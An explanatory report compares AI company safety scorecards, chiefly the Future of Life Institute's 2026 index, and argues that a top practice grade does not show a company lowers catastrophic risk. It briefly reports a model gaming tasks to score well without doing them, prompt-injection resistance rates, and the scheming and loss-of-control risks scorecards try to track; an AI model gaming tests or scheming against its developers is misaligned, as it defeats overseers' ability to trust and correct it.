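# What AI Safety Indices Measure, and Why a Top Score Does Not Show That a Company Lowers Risk

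## What is the difference between grading a company's practices and judging its effect on risk?

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts grade AI companies on safety. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the fourth edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ranked first of nine. Several of the reviewers also described Anthropic and its rival OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own staff acknowledged this danger in June, writing that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems" (quoted in 6abc, *Anthropic warns that AI could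 soon escape human control*).

Anthropic's high rank is compatible with the charge of racing. The rank reflects how carefully the company behaves, while the charge concerns how that behaviour affects everyone else, including what other companies do in response.

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. The boundary is imprecise. The institute looks for companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that once did and still invest in new ones. It kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the 2026 edition, although DeepSeek had no top-ten model when the institute made its selection.

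A practice-based index, such as the institute's, scores what a company does, promises and discloses about safety. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, and group the indicators into six domains, each of which gets a grade. Some of the evidence concerns results, including how models perform on safety benchmarks, but no indicator covers whether a company speeds up its competitors.

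Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm so large that humanity might not recover. A 2024 survey of AI researchers described the worst case as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, put the chance of AI causing this at 10% or more. If the true figure is anywhere near that, a company that raises or lowers it by one percentage point has done something more important than almost anything a safety index grades it on.

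### Four things that "safe company" can mean

Someone who calls a company safe may mean that it follows careful procedures, such as testing its models before release, publishing the results, protecting employees who report problems and keeping its promises. These procedures are most of what a practice-based index grades, but readers easily take a high grade as a broader claim about safety. Within days of the July ranking, Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, turned Anthropic's first place into "the safest AI company in the world".

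Someone who calls a company safe may also mean that its products are safe. Careful procedures make this more likely but don't guarantee it, since a company can test a model thoroughly, find that it misbehaves, and publish the finding. Product safety also varies a good deal within one company, so "safe" in this sense describes a particular model facing a particular hazard better than it describes a whole company. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some results from a tracker of model behavior run by the startup Gray Swan. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task at a rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed, with attackers getting through within 15 attempts 2.3%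 of the time.

Low total harm is different again, because it depends on how much people use the products and what they use them for. If a model does serious harm once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it causes a thousand serious harms a day. A model ten times as dangerous per use, but used only a million times a day, causes ten. The purpose of the use also matters. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which according to Krishan killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role the system had played in it. If the link is real, no benchmark score for the model would have captured that harm.

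Lastly, the speaker may mean that the world is safer because the company exists. That depends on both the harm from the company's own products and what the company leads others to do. For example, rivals may rush to keep up with it or copy its safeguards, and legislators may follow its advice.

One person can judge a company favourably in one of these senses and unfavourably in the other. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a protest against the company, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". One signatory was Max Tegmark, founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier.

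Tegmark is not necessarily contradicting his own index. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, and ranking first does not make even a company's practices safe. As the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The signatories' opening charge, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", also concerns its effect on the world rather than its practices. They blur the distinction by adding that the company has weakened its safety pledges, which is a complaint about practices that the institute's reviewers also make.

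### A careful driver in a street race

Careful procedures do not necessarily make the world safer. For example, a driver keeps his brakes and tyres in perfect order, always wears a seat belt and has never hit anyone. One evening, at a red light, he revs his engine at three other cars, and when the light changes all four race through the town. He takes the corners better than the others, but two streets on, one of them, whose brakes are poor, hits a pedestrian.

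An inspector who graded the four drivers on maintenance, skill and record would rightly rank the careful one first. The grades would also be useful, especially to the driver with poor brakes. But if the careful driver had stayed at home, the other three would have driven home at a normal speed. By starting the race, he increased the danger from their cars by more than his care reduced the danger from his own.

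The result is different if the other three were going to race anyway. The careful driver joins them, takes the lead and holds the pace down through the narrow streets. He has made the evening safer with the same car and the same habits. The two cases differ in what the others would have done without him, and the inspector could not find that out by examining his car, however thoroughly.

Frontier developers tend to defend themselves with the second version. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes their leaders' position in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res. They say that they cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition". The Week's *Anthropic* relays a similar account from The New York Times, which says Amodei believes both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that our survival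 depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Soares does not claim to know whether building it on those terms is right, but he thinks anyone who takes the job on has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. For the driver, that would mean trying to get the race called off.

### Net effect as a subtraction

The comparison that the driver's case calls for has a name. The counterfactual is the world as it would have been without the company, or without the particular action, that one is judging. The company's net effect on risk is then a difference between two worlds:

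**net effect = risk of catastrophe with the company − risk of catastrophe without it**

A positive result means that the company makes catastrophe more likely, and a negative result means that it makes catastrophe less likely. Both terms count every AI catastrophe, whoever built the system that causes it, so net effect differs from the total harm done by the company's own products.

In an invented example, the risk without company A is 10%, all of it from A's rivals. With A in the market, A's own systems add 1 percentage point, and the rivals cut corners to keep up, which raises the risk from their systems to 12%. The total is 13%, so A's net effect is +3 points, only one of which comes from A's own systems. If the rivals instead copy A's safeguards, the risk from their systems falls to 7%. The total is then 8% and A's net effect is −2 points, even though A's own practices and products are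 the same in both cases.

A company can raise risk through acceleration, which means making dangerous levels of AI capability arrive earlier than they otherwise would, either directly or by pressing rivals to go faster. Researchers and governments then have less time to prepare. Zarkesh (2026), who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting, believes that the company significantly accelerated the race, partly by advancing the frontier itself and partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*). CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls that strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably "counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. A company can have both effects at once, and whether it raises or lowers risk overall depends on which is larger.

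Imagining the world without the company also requires considering what its people and money would have done instead. If nobody had founded Anthropic, some of its researchers and some of its investors' money would presumably have gone to other developers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had previously worked on training AI models at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

A company's effect on risk also depends on whether we compare the present with a world in which Anthropic never existed or one in which it closes tomorrow. Zarkesh finds the company's net impact so far hard to justify, but thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI development for the better. A person can consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still not want it to close, because closing it would not undo any acceleration that has already happened and would lose that influence.

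### What each judgement is for

A practice grade is useful for improving a company and for holding it to its commitments. The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, which puts their reputations at stake. Alongside its grades, it gives each company specific advice. Its 2026 recommendations include that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that Anthropic restore its pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it reaches set danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. Companies have made such promises in their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

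Because the frameworks are public, an outsider can compare this year's version with last year's. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Noticing these changes doesn't require a theory of how the AI race would otherwise have gone.

A judgement of a company's net effect on risk matters when deciding whether to join it, fund it or favour it over others. Zarkesh left Anthropic in part because of lost confidence "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed", but gave it a great deal of credit for its safety research, its openness and some significant sacrifices. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". The National reported that Tegmark urged investors to think twice before buying the shares. Zarkesh says that colleagues who think Anthropic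 is more likely than its competitors to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. First place in a ranking of practices supports only the part of that reasoning about Anthropic being more careful, and does not show whether keeping a careful company ahead makes the race as a whole more dangerous.

All of these are opinions about a world that nobody can observe. Zarkesh's is based on two years inside Anthropic and hundreds of conversations since, some of them with people at rival developers, who have their own reasons to find Anthropic too suspicious of its rivals. The reviewers who wrote about racing are not a neutral sample either, since several of them have long-standing worries about advanced AI, as Axios points out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A sceptic can look up the documents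 behind their grades for practices, but to assess their claim about racing towards a loss of control, the sceptic has to weigh an argument about what other companies would have done.

That makes the practice grade the firmer of the two judgements, but it cannot replace the judgement about risk. An engineer choosing between two frontier developers can learn something from their grades, but very little about whether to work at a frontier developer at all. A judgement about risk cannot replace the practice grade either. Even if Anthropic raises the risk on balance, its models are in use, and better testing would make them less dangerous. If it lowers the risk on balance, a hole in its security would still be worth fixing.

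## How does the FLI AI Safety Index turn evidence into grades?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives outside experts the evidence its staff have collected, then averages the letter grades the experts assign. It publishes the index about twice a year. Earlier editions came out in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, and in late August 2026 FLI listed the July 2026 edition as its latest.

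The institute publishes the dossier in an appendix, so an outsider can follow most of the grading process, but not how a reviewer turns many pages of facts into one letter grade.

### Who gets graded, and on what evidence

The institute consulted Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, on 11 April to help judge which companies were at the frontier in 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral. The previous edition covered the same companies except Mistral. Capability therefore helps decide which companies are graded, but it is not a formal factor in their grades.

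Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it is public, such as research papers, company policies, testimony, news reports and system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe how they tested it. To fill gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April, with many questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not. Five companies also took part in the previous edition's survey, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

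Not answering the survey can lower a company's grade, both because answering is one of the 37 indicators and because reviewers then have less evidence for other indicators. For example, neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a whistleblowing policy, so they could use the survey to describe their arrangements.

The dossier also summarises the relevant law, including Chinese regulation that some reviewers may not know. Chinese developers publish few voluntary safety commitments, and the institute thinks this may be partly because companies under China's system look to official rules and drafts instead. The reviewers decide how much allowance to make for this.

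The evidence isn't always about the model a reader would expect. For Anthropic, the sheets on risk assessment cover Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described as less capable than its Claude Mythos Preview. In its introduction, the institute singles out Mythos for finding thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but the reviewers graded the testing of Opus 4.7. For xAI, the evidence comes from Grok 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3, depending on the indicator. Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four benchmark indicators, so reviewers had to grade Meta on current harms without them.

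### From letters to an overall grade

The panel has seven members. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are academics who work on AI itself, Robert Trager studies AI governance, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for regulation. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. In each, they give every company a letter from A to F, sometimes with a plus or minus, and may add comments.

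The institute supplies a grading scale for each domain. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The grades measure each company against a fixed standard rather than against its competitors, so all nine companies could pass or all nine could fail.

The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks one indicator matters more than all the others combined can base the grade on it, while another reviewer can almost ignore it.

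The institute then converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F, and 0.3 or so for each plus or minus. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and the overall score is the plain average of the six domains:

**overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6**

The index seems to round that number down to the nearest letter grade, since all the overall grades on the scorecard fit that rule. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 required for a C+, and got a C. In December 2025, it had scored 2.31 and got a C+.

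Two or three one-step changes in reviewers' grades would account for the whole 0.03 drop in OpenAI's overall score. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI's grade from C+ to C, its score in that domain falls by 0.075 and its overall score by a little over 0.01. The institute also added two indicators between the two editions, and Trager joined the panel, so the lower letter grade is weak evidence that anything at OpenAI got worse.

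Weighting the domains equally also gives indicators different weights, because some domains contain more indicators than others. Safety Frameworks has four and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer counted every indicator within a domain equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60.

### What the 37 indicators record

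The institute groups its indicators by subject, but the table below sorts them by the kind of fact they record. Each indicator appears under what a company would mainly have to change to do better on it, judging by the institute's definition.

| What the indicator records | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| A document or promise | 10 | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance; existential safety strategy; company structure and mandate; whistleblowing policy quality; EU Code of Practice; Seoul safety commitments; Superintelligence Statement |
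| A disclosure | 8 | Elicitation methods; whistleblowing policy transparency; system prompts; behaviour specifications; G7 Hiroshima reporting; the institute's survey; serious incident reporting; extreme-risk transparency |
| A test or outside check carried out | 5 | Dangerous capability evaluations; human uplift trials; independent review of evaluations; external testing before release; bug bounties |
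| A model's benchmark result | 4 | HELM Safety; HELM AIR; TrustLLM; Center for AI Safety benchmarks |
| Other conduct, such as a safeguard in use | 9 | Protection against harmful fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for external research; reporting culture and whistleblowing record; policy engagement |
| A real-world outcome | 1 | Major safety incidents and response |

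Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern what a company writes, signs or discloses. Only one mainly concerns harm that has happened, and it is also partly about how the company responded.

Some of these placements are debatable. The four framework indicators go under documents because the reviewers assess published frameworks, although a good framework should also change what a company does. Elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full abilities, goes under disclosures because it is defined by how clearly a company explains those techniques. Military use and reporting culture both draw on past events, so a broader definition of outcomes might include them, which would bring the number of outcome indicators to three.

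The institute added two indicators for the 2026 edition, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The safety incidents indicator seems to have affected the grades. Reviewers said that documented harms lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks, and they criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of children on a large scale.

The institute says that its Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". That is true in the sense that a benchmark score is an outcome of training. But a benchmark records how a model behaves on a test, and nobody is hurt if it fails. (Whether safety benchmarks mostly track general capability is a separate problem.)

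### One indicator followed from evidence to grade

A human uplift trial tests whether access to an AI model makes people better at doing something dangerous. Researchers might give one group a model and another only internet access, then compare how well each group performs a step in making a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute checks whether companies run controlled trials on models without their safety filters, use realistic tasks and relevant experts, and publish the methods and results.

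The dossier reports no trial of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but it reports two of the previous model, Opus 4.6. In one, PhD-level experts were asked to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. OpenAI's entry reads "Not Mentioned", with a note that no randomised trial had appeared since the GPT-5 system card. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro system card mentions no trial either, but the dossier describes one that Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran with several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measured whether novices did better at physical laboratory work with AI than with the internet alone. The entries for the other six companies read "Not Mentioned".

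A reviewer could give partial credit for trials of a slightly older model, because they provide some evidence about its successor. On a stricter reading, all nine companies fail, because none ran a trial on the model under assessment. The published findings reflect the stricter reading and list the missing trials among the industry's "near-universal omissions". One reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector".

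The reviewer then combines this judgement with five others, on matters such as bug bounties and external testing, into a single letter grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in the domain. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether Anthropic's two earlier trials helped its grade, because reviewers don't grade indicators separately and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

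Uplift trials have a modest effect on a company's overall score. If a reviewer weighted all six indicators equally, the trials would make up one thirty-sixth of that score, and going from the worst possible performance to an A on them would add about 0.11 points.

All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned" on the neighbouring indicator, independent review of safety evaluations. This would not affect a pure ranking, but it limits every company's grade because the grades are absolute and only companies with such a review can get an A.

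### Where the pace of development can enter a grade

None of the 37 indicators measures how far or how fast a company has advanced the frontier, so a company could release a model a year ahead of its rivals and the lead would not appear in the dossier. Pace can still influence a grade in several places.

Racing would most naturally lower a company's grade in the Existential Safety domain. One of the domain's four indicators is whether a company has published a credible, detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe, and a reviewer might reasonably think that no strategy is credible at the current speed of development. Reviewers in this domain accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards recursive self-improvement, yet both companies got a D+, the highest grade given there. According to the institute, the leading companies scored above the rest only because of their research record and their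 support for outside researchers. If the accusation lowered the two companies' grades, it did not lower them enough to cancel that advantage.

The averaging also limits how much such a charge can lower a company's overall score. If every reviewer of the domain had given Anthropic an F for racing, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, and it would still have ranked first.

Pause commitments count toward the grade in the Safety Frameworks domain. In the indicator on risk analysis, the institute looks for rules of the form "if the risk reaches this level, then we take that measure". The measure can be to stop development, as OpenAI's framework provides for at its highest level of dangerous capability. Reviewers can therefore give a company credit for a firm promise to stop and mark it down for weakening that promise, as they did in their comments on all four companies that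 had done so.

One reviewer went further and wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Judging a company's net effect requires claims like this about how its behaviour affects other companies. No indicator covers such effects, but the reviewer could raise this one because reviewers may comment on and weigh whatever they consider important.

A pause commitment still says little about speed, since a company can approach the threshold as fast as it likes without breaking its word.

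One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. This is the only indicator about holding back development, and it just records whether a company has signed. The indicator on policy engagement can also be relevant to the pace of development, since a company's lobbying may help or hinder laws that would slow it down. On this indicator, reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and for its connection to a political fund called Leading the Future.

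The dossier does contain one measurement of speed, under dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic tracks how quickly its models are improving to find out whether AI is accelerating its own development, and it reported no sustained doubling of the rate. According to the dossier, the aim was to isolate the acceleration due to AI, "not aggregate lab pace", so Anthropic deliberately left out what its researchers and computing budget contribute to the race. The indicator mainly concerns whether a company runs such tests, so a company could earn credit for measuring its own acceleration carefully.

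Reviewers can also bring in their own views beyond the indicators, and some have strong views about the AI race. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Russell said that the capabilities race had become more extreme. Whether either of them lowered any grades because of these views is confidential.

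### What the institute says it cannot see

The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". A company that exaggerates its testing could therefore get a better grade than one that describes the same testing honestly.

Secrecy causes the opposite error, because companies choose what to disclose and the institute often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this when they assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported either. Both readings are reasonable, but they would lead to different grades.

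The index omits some important practices because the institute lacks information about them. For example, the institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This is a serious gap, because a thief who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks from their models. But a test of whether Claude can break into computers provides little evidence of how well Anthropic protects Claude's weights.

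Safety culture is also hard to observe, and the institute says its focus on documents may undervalue it. Two companies can have the same written procedure for delaying a release, but engineers at one may know that nobody who uses it gets promoted. Interviews with staff might reveal this difference, which a policy document won't show.

The institute also accepts that its measures of current harm largely miss effects such as the erosion of users' independent thinking and the concentration of power, and expects them to understate the true harm. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and treating companies consistently. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but the institute would then have to decide for everyone how much a bug bounty matters compared with an external test.

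### The institute as grader and campaigner

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy and uses the index to do so. Its newsletter issue *Wrapping up 2025* placed the winter scorecard just above an attack on a White House order against state AI laws. In the release for the 2026 edition, which Axios quoted, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff".

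Two indicators concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. A company can therefore improve its grade by cooperating with the institute or backing its campaign. Both indicators have some justification, because answering detailed questions about safety is a real form of transparency and a company's stance on superintelligence is relevant to extreme risk. But the second indicator records only whether a company signed, and a company could take the danger seriously while having good reasons to reject a ban on superintelligence.

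The direct effect on grades is small. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, these two together would make up one thirtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.13 points. That can still change a grade near a cutoff. xAI, which did not answer the survey, scored 0.65 and got an F. A D- required 0.7, and full credit for the survey alone could have added about 0.07.

The institute has more influence over the grades through its choice of what to grade. It notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk, but it includes the subject because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need. This domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and every company did badly in it. Someone who thinks existential risk from AI is far-fetched would drop the domain, which would raise every company's average, while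 someone who thinks it is the main issue would give the domain much more weight.

Several safeguards limit the institute's control over the result. The outside panel assigns the grades, and the institute says it chose the panel's members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The institute also uses other organisations' work, including framework indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. It says it applied the same search procedures to every company. It also kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it harder to adjust the test to produce a desired result.

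The reviewers have no financial ties to the companies, but that does not make them representative of expert opinion. The institute selects them, and two of them, Revanur and Krueger, founded organisations concerned with AI. Revanur's organisation lobbies for regulation. A panel of people less worried about AI might have graded more leniently.

The institute's politics give more reason to doubt the severity of the grades than the order of the companies. A campaigner who wants to show that the industry is unsafe has a motive to give every company a low grade, but no obvious motive to rank Anthropic above OpenAI. Tegmark's later protest against Anthropic also suggests that the ranking did not simply reflect which companies he preferred.

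The best safeguard on the grades is that the institute publishes its evidence. On one of Stanford's safety benchmarks, for instance, Google's and xAI's models both average 0.87. But Google's average leaves out a zero on one of the five component tests, which measures social bias. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. The zero may well reflect a technical fault rather than a biased model, but readers can see it and ask about it. A sceptic can also leave out the two indicators that concern the institute's own projects, choose different weights and regrade the companies from the same evidence.

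## What do the other scorecards measure, and do they agree?

Other organisations have graded many of the same companies on different evidence, and their results offer a partial check on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic ranks first on two of the three other scorecards discussed here, and OpenAI ranks first on the third. The order of the other companies depends a good deal on whether a scorecard counts written promises, preparations for catastrophe, or public evidence that a company has done what it said.

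### Scoring what companies promise

SaferAI, the French non-profit that supplied some of the institute's framework indicators, grades only safety frameworks. Its latest study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), scored the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Companies that made the promise but never published a framework, such as Mistral, get no score.

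SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, considered every public document. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and counting everything could favour them. They also thought that a research paper might describe an experiment the company had since dropped, whereas a framework is a standing commitment.

The scorecard has 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk), each worth a quarter of the total, and individual criteria have different weights. On each criterion a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% for naming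 the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42 may have learned good practice from SaferAI, or may have learned only to word a framework the way SaferAI likes.

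A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. (The study's abstract gives 51%. The discrepancy comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28% in the executive summary and 39% in the results. Since 28% is OpenAI's own score in that dimension, 54% looks like the right figure.) It is less clear whether copying these provisions would make anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues call it a potentially substantial improvement only by assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. They also point out that 16 of the 65 best scores belong to companies away from the frontier, which may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

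The study assesses the "presence of commitments, not quality", according to its list of limitations. A company can score well for defining danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also score well for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an incompetent auditor. The scores also don't show whether companies keep their commitments. xAI got 75% for its commitment to inform the public about risks, although it had committed to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

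Readers can easily mistake these ratings of frameworks for ratings of practices, because the scoring scale describes a 75% score as one where "implementation appears thorough", although the raters saw only the document. The headline of Semafor's report on an earlier round, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), also refers to practices. The frameworks may well describe poor practices, but a company could also manage risk better than its framework suggests.

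Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because it applies to the May 2025 version of the company's policy. That version got 50% on the criterion for pausing development, tied for the highest of the 12. The February 2026 version removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point, so it could lose first place without that credit unless the new version scores better on other criteria.

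### Scoring preparations and public evidence

On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on what they were doing to prevent an existential catastrophe from future AI. He listed actions a company could take, grouped them into categories, and weighted the actions and categories by their current importance for safety and by how informative the evidence was. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The table gives the last scores for five companies in six categories, except that the planning scores date from July 2025.

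| AI Lab Watch category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Doing and sharing safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Preparing to protect model weights and code | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
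| Planning for danger to arrive soon | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No company scored above 8% on preparing for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims and undermines their safety measures to gain power. The companies did best on research, which they were already doing, and worst on defences they would need later.

Stein-Perlman told visitors that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the weights and scores were largely judgment calls. When he replaced the site's older scorecard with the one announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. The best available answer is that it is a weighted share of one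 person's list of desirable actions. It is not a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and a company that moved from 20% to 40% would not have halved any risk.

Scoring companies against their own promises depends less on one person's priorities. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies this way on eight commitments they had signed between July 2023 and July 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, such as whether the company offers bounties to people who find flaws. A company got the point only if material it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

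OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all with at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership probably helped their scores directly, because four of the 30 indicators concern sharing information, including one on setting up or joining a forum for it. These companies also publish a lot, and SaferAI tried to avoid a bias toward companies that do.

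A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have good security reasons for saying little about how it guards its weights. They also note that the commitment is a poor fit for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

Wang and colleagues took their method from the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on how much they disclose. Disclosure is an even narrower measure. A developer that openly described a dangerous practice would score higher than one that avoided it without saying so.

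### Where the rankings differ

The next table ranks five companies only against each other, except for the White House commitments, where it gives their places among all 16 companies. It includes the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which is closest in date to the last AI Lab Watch scores, and the December 2025 edition, which is closest to the period that SaferAI assessed. The AI Lab Watch ranks use an unweighted average of the six categories above, which gives Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5.5%, close to the weighted totals of 20% and 5% that Stelling and colleagues cite.

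| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Stelling and colleagues, safety frameworks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | 2–6 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 2–6 of 16 | 2–6 of 16 | Not scored |

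The most striking disagreement is that SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind. Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%, so slightly different judgements on a few criteria could reverse the order, and the two are better treated as tied. Even a tie needs explaining, because the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.08 and Meta 1.10 in December 2025.

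Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard counts. Meta's framework gives more detail on how a model might cause a catastrophe and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also give credit for research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger. On AI Lab Watch, for instance, Google DeepMind's research score is about twice Meta's.

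This explains most of the gap but probably not all of it, because the institute also grades frameworks separately. In July 2025 its reviewers gave both companies a D+ in that domain, which fits SaferAI's nearly equal scores. In December they raised Google DeepMind to a C+ and left Meta at a D+. SaferAI, however, had lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores because the company's new framework was vaguer than the old one. So the two groups of experts reached different conclusions even though both were reading frameworks. SaferAI's rules deduct marks for discretionary wording, while the institute's reviewers decide for themselves how much it matters.

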